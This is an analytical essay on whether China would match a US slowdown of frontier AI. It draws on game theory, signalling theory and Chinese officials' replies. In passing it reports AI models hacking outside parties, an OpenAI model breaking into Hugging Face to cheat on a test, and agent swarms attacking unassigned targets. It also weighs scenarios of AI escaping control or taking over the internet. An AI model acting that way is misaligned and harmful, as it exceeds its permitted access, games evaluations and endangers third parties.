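# Does China's engagement with AI safety show that it would match Western restraint?

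## The claim that China would not match a Western slowdown

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 many people who build these systems in the United States began to ask for a slower pace. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, later endorsed the letter, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both companies had disclosed in July that some of their internal models had hacked outside parties.

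Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, not stopping it as a pause or moratorium would. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, does not count longer safety testing before release as pacing, because a company that holds back a finished model can keep building the next one at full speed.

The most common objection to these proposals is that China would not slow down and would take the lead, so Western countries would give up their advantage and the world would be no safer. China has issued guidance on AI safety and opened talks about it with Washington, which makes it hard to claim that Beijing does not care about the subject. People often confuse whether China cares about AI safety with whether it would hold back its own developers because the United States held back American ones, but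 these are separate questions.

### Who makes the argument

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the official in charge of AI talks with Beijing, made this claim on 8 September 2026 at a Washington event organised by the news site Breitbart. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that he also said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter".

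Five days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government stepped in (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he ruled out a moratorium on 15 September "because then we will lose our edge to China", and that he also said AI companies should slow down if they want to. It is odd to hold both positions, since a slowdown shrinks the lead by the same amount whether Congress or a company chooses it. Perhaps he assumed that companies would speed up again before they lost the lead. He also expected Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to "make commitments to one another" on AI, so he did not treat Chinese restraint as impossible.

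President Donald Trump's reasoning is different. On 14 September he called the fears about AI a hoax and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS! We are leading China," in a post quoted by Raj (2026) in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. After a summit with Xi later that month, he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology "because we're leading by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Someone who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to slow down, even if China offers to do the same. Bessent's reason, however, is a prediction about Chinese conduct, which evidence could in principle overturn. The Center for American Progress noticed this and offered a hopeful reading, that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, and a gloomy one, that it would not.

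Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of this argument against regulation back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests before powerful models were released, would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defended Trump's repeal of an executive order by President Biden by saying the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

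### Three claims in one argument

Taken apart, the argument contains three claims:

1. China ignores AI safety.
2. China would therefore not match Western restraint.
3. A Western slowdown would therefore hand China the lead.

The claim that China ignores AI safety is wrong. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing set up, Xi called for AI that is "always under human control". China's cyberspace regulator has updated its AI safety governance framework, which covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possible loss of human control over AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Chinese scientists have discussed international regulation at a panel on Capitol Hill, and Beijing has its own AI safety consultancy, Concordia AI. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent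 said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Nothing in that list commits China to slow the growth of its most capable systems. The Trump administration joined the same dialogue and agreed to the same alert channel in the month that the president refused to slow AI development. Taking part therefore does not show that either country would slow down.

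A government can also fear AI and still decline to restrain its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model, since the party believes it controls its own companies. This is a guess about private beliefs, but if it is right, Chinese concern about safety would lead Beijing to want American restraint much more than its own. Conversely, a government indifferent to the risks might accept limits to avoid trade penalties or because the race was costing too much. So disproving the claim that China ignores safety removes one reason to expect it to keep racing, but doesn't show that it would slow down.

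Whether a slowdown would lose the American lead depends on how large the lead is. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers carried on as before, the United States would lose six months of its lead. A full pause of the same length would reduce it by twelve months. Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reported that in April 2026 Bessent put the lead at three to six months, which a year at half speed would eliminate. ChinaTalk cites an average gap of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, which would leave the United States about a month ahead. Bessent and Johnson were both arguing against stopping, which would reduce the lead the most, while the open letter asked for pacing.

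Even this sum probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models, so they would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that a slowdown is easier to combine with keeping the lead than many people assume. If Chinese AI slowed for this reason, the slowing would not result from a decision in Beijing, so it would not be reciprocity.

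Some advocates of pacing accept that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote this in his September essay on the subject. But nobody has named a lead that would be large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead is far enough and getting no clear answer. Judging by the policies, she writes, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She also examines the advantages that people cite as evidence that China is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but she doubts that this would matter much during a slowdown, because electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. If no measured gap ever counts as sufficient, evidence could not correct the claim about losing the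 lead.

### The charge that the race argument blocks regulation on both sides

Critics go further and say that the argument helps to produce the behaviour it predicts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the belief makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, if regulation slows innovation, and if racing ahead makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained through speed soon disappears. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that a country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, to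 biological weapons in more hands and eventually to systems that nobody can control, whoever built them first.

His title describes what happens when two countries reason this way at once. Officials in each point to the other as the reason for not regulating, both end up with weaker rules, and international coordination shrinks to declarations without force. There is some evidence of this effect inside China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Chinese commentators also have their own version of Bessent's line. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that "no company will actually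 slow down," referring to the American firms calling for restraint (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

Transformer also questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power to build it. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build it.

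These criticisms weaken the argument against regulation more than the prediction about China. Most safety rules would delay development far less than a deliberate slowdown would, so a case for testing requirements or liability is not a case for pacing. Abiri's point about short-lived leads even counts against pacing, because a modest slowdown could erase a lead of a few months. The account of mutual blocking explains why neither government has acted and gives a reason to hope that China would act if Washington did, but an overheard remark from one meeting is weak evidence that it would.

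### Three things that "reciprocate" can mean

Reciprocation here means that China limits its frontier AI because the United States or its allies limit theirs. This could happen in at least three ways, which would require different things of Beijing.

China might follow of its own accord if the United States slowed first and demanded nothing in return. This would require the most Chinese goodwill, since China could gain ground by carrying on, and Bessent's sentence is most plausible as a prediction about this case. The signs from China are consistent with that prediction. When asked in September about the American calls to slow down, a foreign ministry spokesman complained about "fearmongering", and Mint noted that senior figures in Chinese AI have generally not proposed slowing as a safety measure.

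China might instead accept a conditional offer, meaning a stated commitment to a defined limit that takes effect, or continues, only if the other side accepts a comparable one. China could not gain by waiting, because the United States would continue at full speed if China refused. Whether China accepted would depend on the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and he concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The United States can risk a slowdown because it is ahead, but its lead also makes a slowdown harder to agree on, at least if both sides freeze where they stand. An October commentary in Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, accepted the principle of "reciprocal constraints"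 but warned that talk of arms control could disguise one-sided ones. The commentary is not binding, but it distinguishes an offer with comparable limits from a demand that China stay behind.

The remaining possibility is that China keeps to a verified agreement. Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping to a limit, so what matters is what China could hide rather than what it wants. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue that a global halt to frontier training could last a decade or more if governments stopped the production of chips suited to training. Such chips require the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes. Training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone cheating would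 have to disguise what all those chips were doing. They concede that a small model trained on a single computer might escape detection. Their scheme also needs both governments to consent to controls on their chip supply, and Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he would not allow regulation to "control and stifle" AI, as AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

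The same government could give a different answer in each case. A Chinese leadership that wants the lead above all but dislikes an open race in which it is behind would exploit an unconditional American slowdown. It might well accept equal limits, because it would prefer them to the race, but it would then cheat unless it expected to be caught. The foreign ministry's complaint in September was a response to American calls for both a slowdown and tighter curbs on Chinese developers, so it is poor evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of equal limits.

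## What talk and costly action reveal about a rival's intentions

Neither government can observe the other's intentions, so each has to infer them from what the other says and does. Political scientists have worked on this problem since the Cold War, mostly with game theory, which describes a conflict by listing what each side can choose and how much it values each outcome. Two small games show that the inference is hard because a government that would never slow down can behave exactly like one that would gladly slow down if its rival did too.

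### Two games that can both end in a race

In both games the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint. The numbers give the value of each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American value first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

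If Washington expects China to restrain itself, it values racing at 4 and restraint at 3. If it expects China to race, it values racing at 2 and restraint at 1. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for Beijing, so both race and get 2 when mutual restraint would have given each 3. More trust would not help, because neither side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" would be right if Beijing valued the outcomes this way.

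The assurance game swaps two of the values, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone 3:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the best choice is to do whatever the other side does. If p is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half.

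The threshold of one half depends on these numbers. In general it is L / (L + G), where L is the loss from restraint when the other side races (2 − 1 = 1) and G is the gain from restraint when the other side also restrains itself (4 − 3 = 1). If restraint alone were worth −2, L would be 4 and each side would need to be 80% sure that the other would restrain itself. If a mutual race were worth 1.25, almost as bad as restraint alone, L would be 0.25 and a 20% chance would be enough.

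In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt, an older version of the assurance game. Hunters who work together trap a stag and eat well, but the plan fails if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Jervis argued that because states have no authority above them to enforce promises, they can end up worse off than necessary even when all of them want to preserve the status quo. He also argued that cooperation is more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and brings the exploiter little gain, when mutual cooperation is very beneficial and mutual conflict very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

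Real fear of AI could move a government from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game. A leadership that expects the winner of a race to lose control of its AI will value winning less, perhaps less than a joint slowdown. Even then, if it sees only a 30% chance that its rival would hold back, restraint is worth 1.9 to it and racing 2.3, so it races. From outside, it looks the same as a government that wants to win whatever the consequences. So neither Chinese alarm about AI nor Chinese investment in it is enough to show how Beijing would respond to a limit it believed the United States would keep.

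### Which game the two countries are playing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower would also endanger its maker if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overturn the democracy that built it. They conclude that these dangers make winning worth less than it looks, and that a state would race only if it believed that others would.

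Katzke and Futerman assume these beliefs for the sake of argument, so their conclusion applies only to governments that share them. A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth has less reason to fear winning and might still see being the only one racing as its best outcome. China's AI+ strategy, which does not mention artificial general intelligence, looks more like the plan of such a government.

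In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading state and a trailing state that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race, which carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state's incentives depend on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. As the relative harm grows, a race that neither side will leave can become an assurance game, in which each side will pause if it expects the other to, and then a situation in which each side pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect, because neither side can then be confident that racing would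 be worthwhile.

The model also allows for a case that fits Bessent's argument. The leader is afraid of catastrophe and likely to win anyway, so it pauses. The trailing state is less afraid and sees a small chance to overtake, so it races. If this describes the United States and China, distrust is not the obstacle, and reassuring Beijing would achieve nothing. Washington would have to change what China stood to gain or lose, which is the purpose of the throttling threat that Salib recommends.

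Roussel and colleagues published the paper as a preprint without peer review, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, states can only pause or race, so it does not cover slowing down. They also stress that a government acts on the cost it perceives, which they argue is rising. Part of their evidence is a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but this does not show what Chinese leaders think.

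In an assurance game, a government can make a race more likely by announcing that it will run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. It warns that if Washington goaded Beijing into racing, the United States could lose to China, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or, along with China, lose to the AI itself. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, so the claim about Washington can hold only for governments.

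### Why a promise is weak evidence and a sacrifice can be strong

A side that intends to race does better if its rival holds back. Its payoff is 4 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint it does not intend. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker about the same whether or not it is sincere. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example, but they still see some value in diplomacy. Officials who stress the same aims year after year provide some noisy evidence about those aims, and their meetings create channels through which governments could later negotiate costlier measures.

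A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter a government unwilling to cooperate from imitating it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by bearing them immediately, as when they mobilise troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon called it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes bluff.

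Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. Of Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs are a signal because they can reveal what a government already wants, while tied hands are a commitment because they change what it will find worthwhile later. China could therefore keep to an AI limit it disliked if the consequences of breaking it were bad enough.

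Fearon was mainly concerned with showing resolve. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how a state could show that it was safe to cooperate with, and discussed Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. His central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. So even a large sacrifice is informative only if an untrustworthy government would find it harder to bear than a trustworthy one would. A Chinese cap on computing power would reveal much more if it stopped a training run already under way than if it lay above anything Chinese companies could reach with the chips they have.

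Scholars disagree about how often such signals are available. Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, expect rivalry even between two governments that mean no harm. Others reply that a well-meaning state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be convincing without putting itself in serious danger. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects, with a caveat about how often cooperation occurred. Such experiments can show that people read signals roughly as the theory says, but the participants have far less to lose than a government that falls behind in AI.

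Even a perfect signal of a rival's intentions can become outdated when its government changes. Jervis notes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a state certain of its rival's present goodwill still has to allow for later aggression, and cannot guarantee its own future good behaviour either. This is a reason to want inspections for any AI limit meant to last for years, however sincere the other side seems when it signs.

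### A worked example

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. In this example, an American official initially sees a 30% chance that China is "willing", meaning that it would accept and keep a limit on its frontier AI if the United States accepted a comparable one.

China then joins talks on AI safety. The official thinks a willing government would do this 95% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time, because joining requires little sacrifice and looks good. Out of 1,000 possible Chinas, 300 would be willing and 700 unwilling. Of these, 285 willing and 560 unwilling governments would join. Willing governments would then be 285 of the 845 that join, so the official's estimate that China is willing rises from 30% to about 34%.

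If China instead adopts a costly limit, which a willing government would do 50% of the time and an unwilling one 10%, the belief rises to about 68%. If it publicly refuses to slow down, which a willing government would do 60% of the time and an unwilling one 90%, the belief falls to about 22%. The table shows these results and how they change under different assumptions.

| What China does | Likelihood if willing | Likelihood if unwilling | Belief after starting at 30% |
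|---|---|---|---|
| Joins talks | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Joins talks, which fewer unwilling governments would join | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Adopts a costly limit | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Adopts a limit that also serves other aims | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| Adopts a limit that costs it little | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Publicly refuses | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Publicly refuses, as many willing governments would | 80% | 90% | 28% |

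Talks are weak evidence under any plausible assumption. A costly limit is stronger evidence only if an unwilling government would rarely adopt one. Governments also restrict AI to censor speech, protect children or favour particular companies, and a limit adopted for such a reason could be almost as uninformative as talks. Anyone using a Chinese rule as evidence therefore has to ask what other purposes it served. A public refusal is also weaker evidence of unwillingness if a willing government would refuse too, perhaps to avoid appearing to give in or to get a better bargain.

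After the first round of talks, later rounds add very little evidence, because a government that attends the first for show will probably attend the rest for the same reason. If the official treated five rounds as five independent signals, they would raise their belief from 30% to 50%, which is more than the evidence supports.

Inaction can also be evidence. On the figures for the costly limit, China's failure to adopt one would lower the probability that it would reciprocate to about 19%, further than an open refusal would. That inference would be unfair if nobody had offered China a comparable limit, since even a willing government will seldom restrain itself first. If a willing China had only a 15% chance of acting alone, its failure to do so would lower the probability from 30% to 29%. Without an offer, the lack of Chinese limits is therefore almost no evidence about whether China would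 reciprocate.

The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. After seeing the same costly limit, an official who began at 10% would reach 36%, and one who began at 50% would reach 83%. Two reasonable people could therefore see China take the same action and still disagree about whether to slow down.

A 68% chance that China is willing to restrain itself may not be enough to justify the United States going first, even though it is above the threshold of one half in the assurance game. The threshold applies to the chance that China actually restrains itself, which also depends on whether China trusts the United States. If there is a 70% chance that a willing China would trust the United States enough to hold back, the chance of restraint drops to about 48%, and racing is still slightly better for the United States.

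### Whether Beijing could believe an American promise

Patell and Guest, who work at the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, study this from China's point of view. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use any large advantage in AI to threaten its rivals' survival, rather than that it would slow down. They worry that a rival who expected such a threat might start a war to prevent it. They treat giving up superintelligence as a separate option, but it would be similarly hard to make that promise believable.

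Two problems make their version especially hard. What they call the power shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold when the United States is much stronger, and a penalty that hurts now may then be trivial. The type shift problem is that the people in charge change, and so do their aims. They compare four kinds of cost that could back up a promise:

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Patell and Guest's assessment |
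|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Helps, but probably too weak alone |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Poorly suited, because an aggressive government would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Fails for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | At once, with some of it back if it keeps its word | Among the more promising, if the stake is large enough |

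Tying hands is a weak signal here because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained by it, and a dominant United States could ignore foreign anger. Sunk costs don't reveal intentions either, because an aggressive government would make any upfront sacrifice that a peaceful one would. It has even more to gain from avoiding an early war, since it plans to dominate later.

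In their formal game, the United States can make its promise not to use a future advantage credible by choosing a large enough penalty, m, for breaking it. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive government would gain V from using it, so even that government keeps its word if m is at least V. Peaceful and aggressive governments then make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing about which one it faces, but it is safe with either. Likewise, in a deal on pacing, Washington would not need to know whether Beijing was sincere if the penalty were large enough and violations could be reliably detected.

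Such a penalty is hard to find. One proposal is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that a stake that looks enormous today might be small to a country with powerful AI, that an aggressive America might take the chips back by force, and that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this now. They also consider building AI systems that would refuse to help attack another country. A rival would then have to check that the known systems behave this way and that no secret ones exist.

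Milder steps can backfire. Stricter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, for example, might reassure a rival, or might suggest that AI-derived weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest conclude that America would find it hard to make a believable promise to a rival that was sure that America would gain decisive power and that it wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure, because several modest measures together might keep its fear below the point where it would attack.

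A promise to slow down is in some ways easier to believe. It concerns what companies do now, so a rival with good monitoring could notice a breach and speed up again before the balance of power had changed. The type shift problem remains, though, because a president could lift a limit that an earlier president had accepted. Trump has said that he does not want to brake at all. Companies cannot easily solve this problem with their own pledges. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power. People who see companies that way may doubt a company's promise to slow down while its government promises to win.

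These doubts also make a Chinese refusal weaker evidence to Washington of Beijing's intentions. The less believable an American limit is, the more often a China that would accept a real one will refuse in public or keep racing. In the example, if a willing government refuses 80% of the time rather than 60%, a refusal lowers the official's belief that China is willing by two points instead of eight.

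## What Chinese officials and experts say about slowing down

In September 2026, Chinese officials and state media responded to an American essay that called for both slower AI development and measures to keep China behind. Their replies could be objections to either proposal, so it is hard to tell whether they were rejecting a slowdown.

### What the Americans proposed

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, asked Washington to help slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It came out in July 2026, shortly after the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Hajdari (2026) reported on it in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing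 wanted to slow down, but she did not report any Chinese reply to the letter.

Dario Amodei took up the employees' phrase on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had advanced much faster because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

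Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He said the steps did not have to come strictly in this order.

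In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to ban the sale of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, pursue smugglers, and make it harder for Chinese users to reach data centres abroad over the internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

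He wanted these measures because he thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that it would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that Beijing might gain geopolitical dominance if America limited itself and China did not. The next day he told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, as Qi reported. So any slowdown by the democracies had to be small enough to preserve the American lead.

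Even an equal slowdown would put China at a disadvantage. If Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, but the Chinese would need a year instead of six months to reach today's American level. Tighter chip controls would make it longer still. A ceiling on capability would help China, because American companies would reach it first and then have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, along with controls intended to preserve the American lead.

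The essay was also not an offer from the United States. Amodei, who wrote it, runs a company, and within two days Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. In November, after Beijing had responded, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still summarised his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### The replies in September

Amodei was unlikely to persuade Beijing when his essay appeared, because Beijing was already in a dispute about American models. On 8 September three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the Ministry of Commerce responded the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), Beijing called distillation a common industry practice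 and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. Anthropic had also just reported stopping attempts by Beijing-linked actors to misuse its Claude models, and the Foreign Ministry had objected to what it called smears.

On 14 September, reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about the American calls to slow down. Xinhua, the state news agency, published his answer in English in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo said that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

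Guo did not say whether China would slow down. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* reports that he did not comment directly on Amodei's proposals, although its headline says China rejects calls for a slowdown. NDTV Profit also described the statement as pushing back against such calls. Translations of the statement differ too. Guo names no one in Xinhua's English version, but the Washington Post, quoted in SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), reported that he accused American executives of spreading "threat narratives". Either version could come from a government that opposes any slowdown or from one that resents Amodei's description of China. However, Guo could have said that China was willing to discuss a joint limit, and he did not.

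The most detailed objections had come a day earlier, in an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily. Its editors wrote that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook". According to La Opinión, they objected to the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also objected that, as they read the plan, America would first choke Chinese development to widen the gap and only then negotiate with Beijing about a slowdown.

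The editors argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control over AI as the technology developed around the world, so they accepted that the risk exists, whereas Trump called the danger a hoax. An editorial in a Party newspaper is a reasonable guide to what the leadership tolerates, but it does not commit the government to anything.

Chinese experts similarly complained about the use of safety concerns for competitive advantage. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, said no country should use AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries' development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He also worried that rivalry would leave the major powers without basic safeguards. Ma Jihua, the telecom analyst who predicted that no company would slow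 down, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought American companies were using the danger as an excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

If officials in Beijing share Ma's view, they might refuse a joint slowdown even if they wanted one, because they would expect the Americans to cheat. But both analysts spoke to a state newspaper, which had good reason to choose people who would say this.

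Some coverage also treated an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, as part of the reply. He published it that weekend in China Cyberspace, a magazine under the country's internet regulator. The Insider, summarising the Washington Post, reports that Chen linked the American initiative directly to export controls. In the passage it quotes, however, Chen writes only that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology. He calls AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between great powers. The passage does not mention a slowdown.

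Chen's article is also unlikely to be a direct reply to Amodei's essay. The Korea Times reports that the article came out on Saturday, the same day as the essay, so Chen had probably written it before he could read Amodei's. The article is better evidence of what the minister already thought, which was that AI is a contest in which America is using its lead to hold others back. Someone who thinks that will examine any American proposal for a hidden advantage.

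### The Hong Kong forum in December

By December, Altman and Amodei had published new essays saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said that slowing down had been a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei also outlined five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. At the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, several senior Chinese AI figures rejected the calls to slow down and said that China should not brake its own industry without good reason, according to the Free Press Journal, which drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post.

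Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, so he is closer to policy than most academics. He said, "Development is paramount," and argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry but should focus on making AI trustworthy. He did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals without human direction.

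This exception only partly overlaps with what Amodei wanted to limit. A model that helps engineers build a more powerful successor, with goals the engineers chose, might fall under Amodei's speed limit but not under Gao's restriction. Gao would restrict a dangerous type of system and let developers improve ordinary frontier models as fast as they could. He also did not make the restriction depend on an American one. China could adopt this safety rule by itself, so accepting it does not show that he would accept a joint limit on pace.

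Xue Lan, who moderated the session and is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a problem for any rule of this kind. If he is right, a developer that waits for clear signs of a model rewriting its goals may notice them too late. Regulators would need to stop development well short of the danger, which could mean slowing ordinary models too. The forum report does not record whether Gao accepted that consequence.

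Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful figures with vested interests setting the pace of AI development, and said that evidence and market forces should set it instead. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. His appeal to evidence leaves room for slowing down if the evidence of danger becomes strong enough. Relying on market forces is less promising, since competition between companies is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting an agreed limit.

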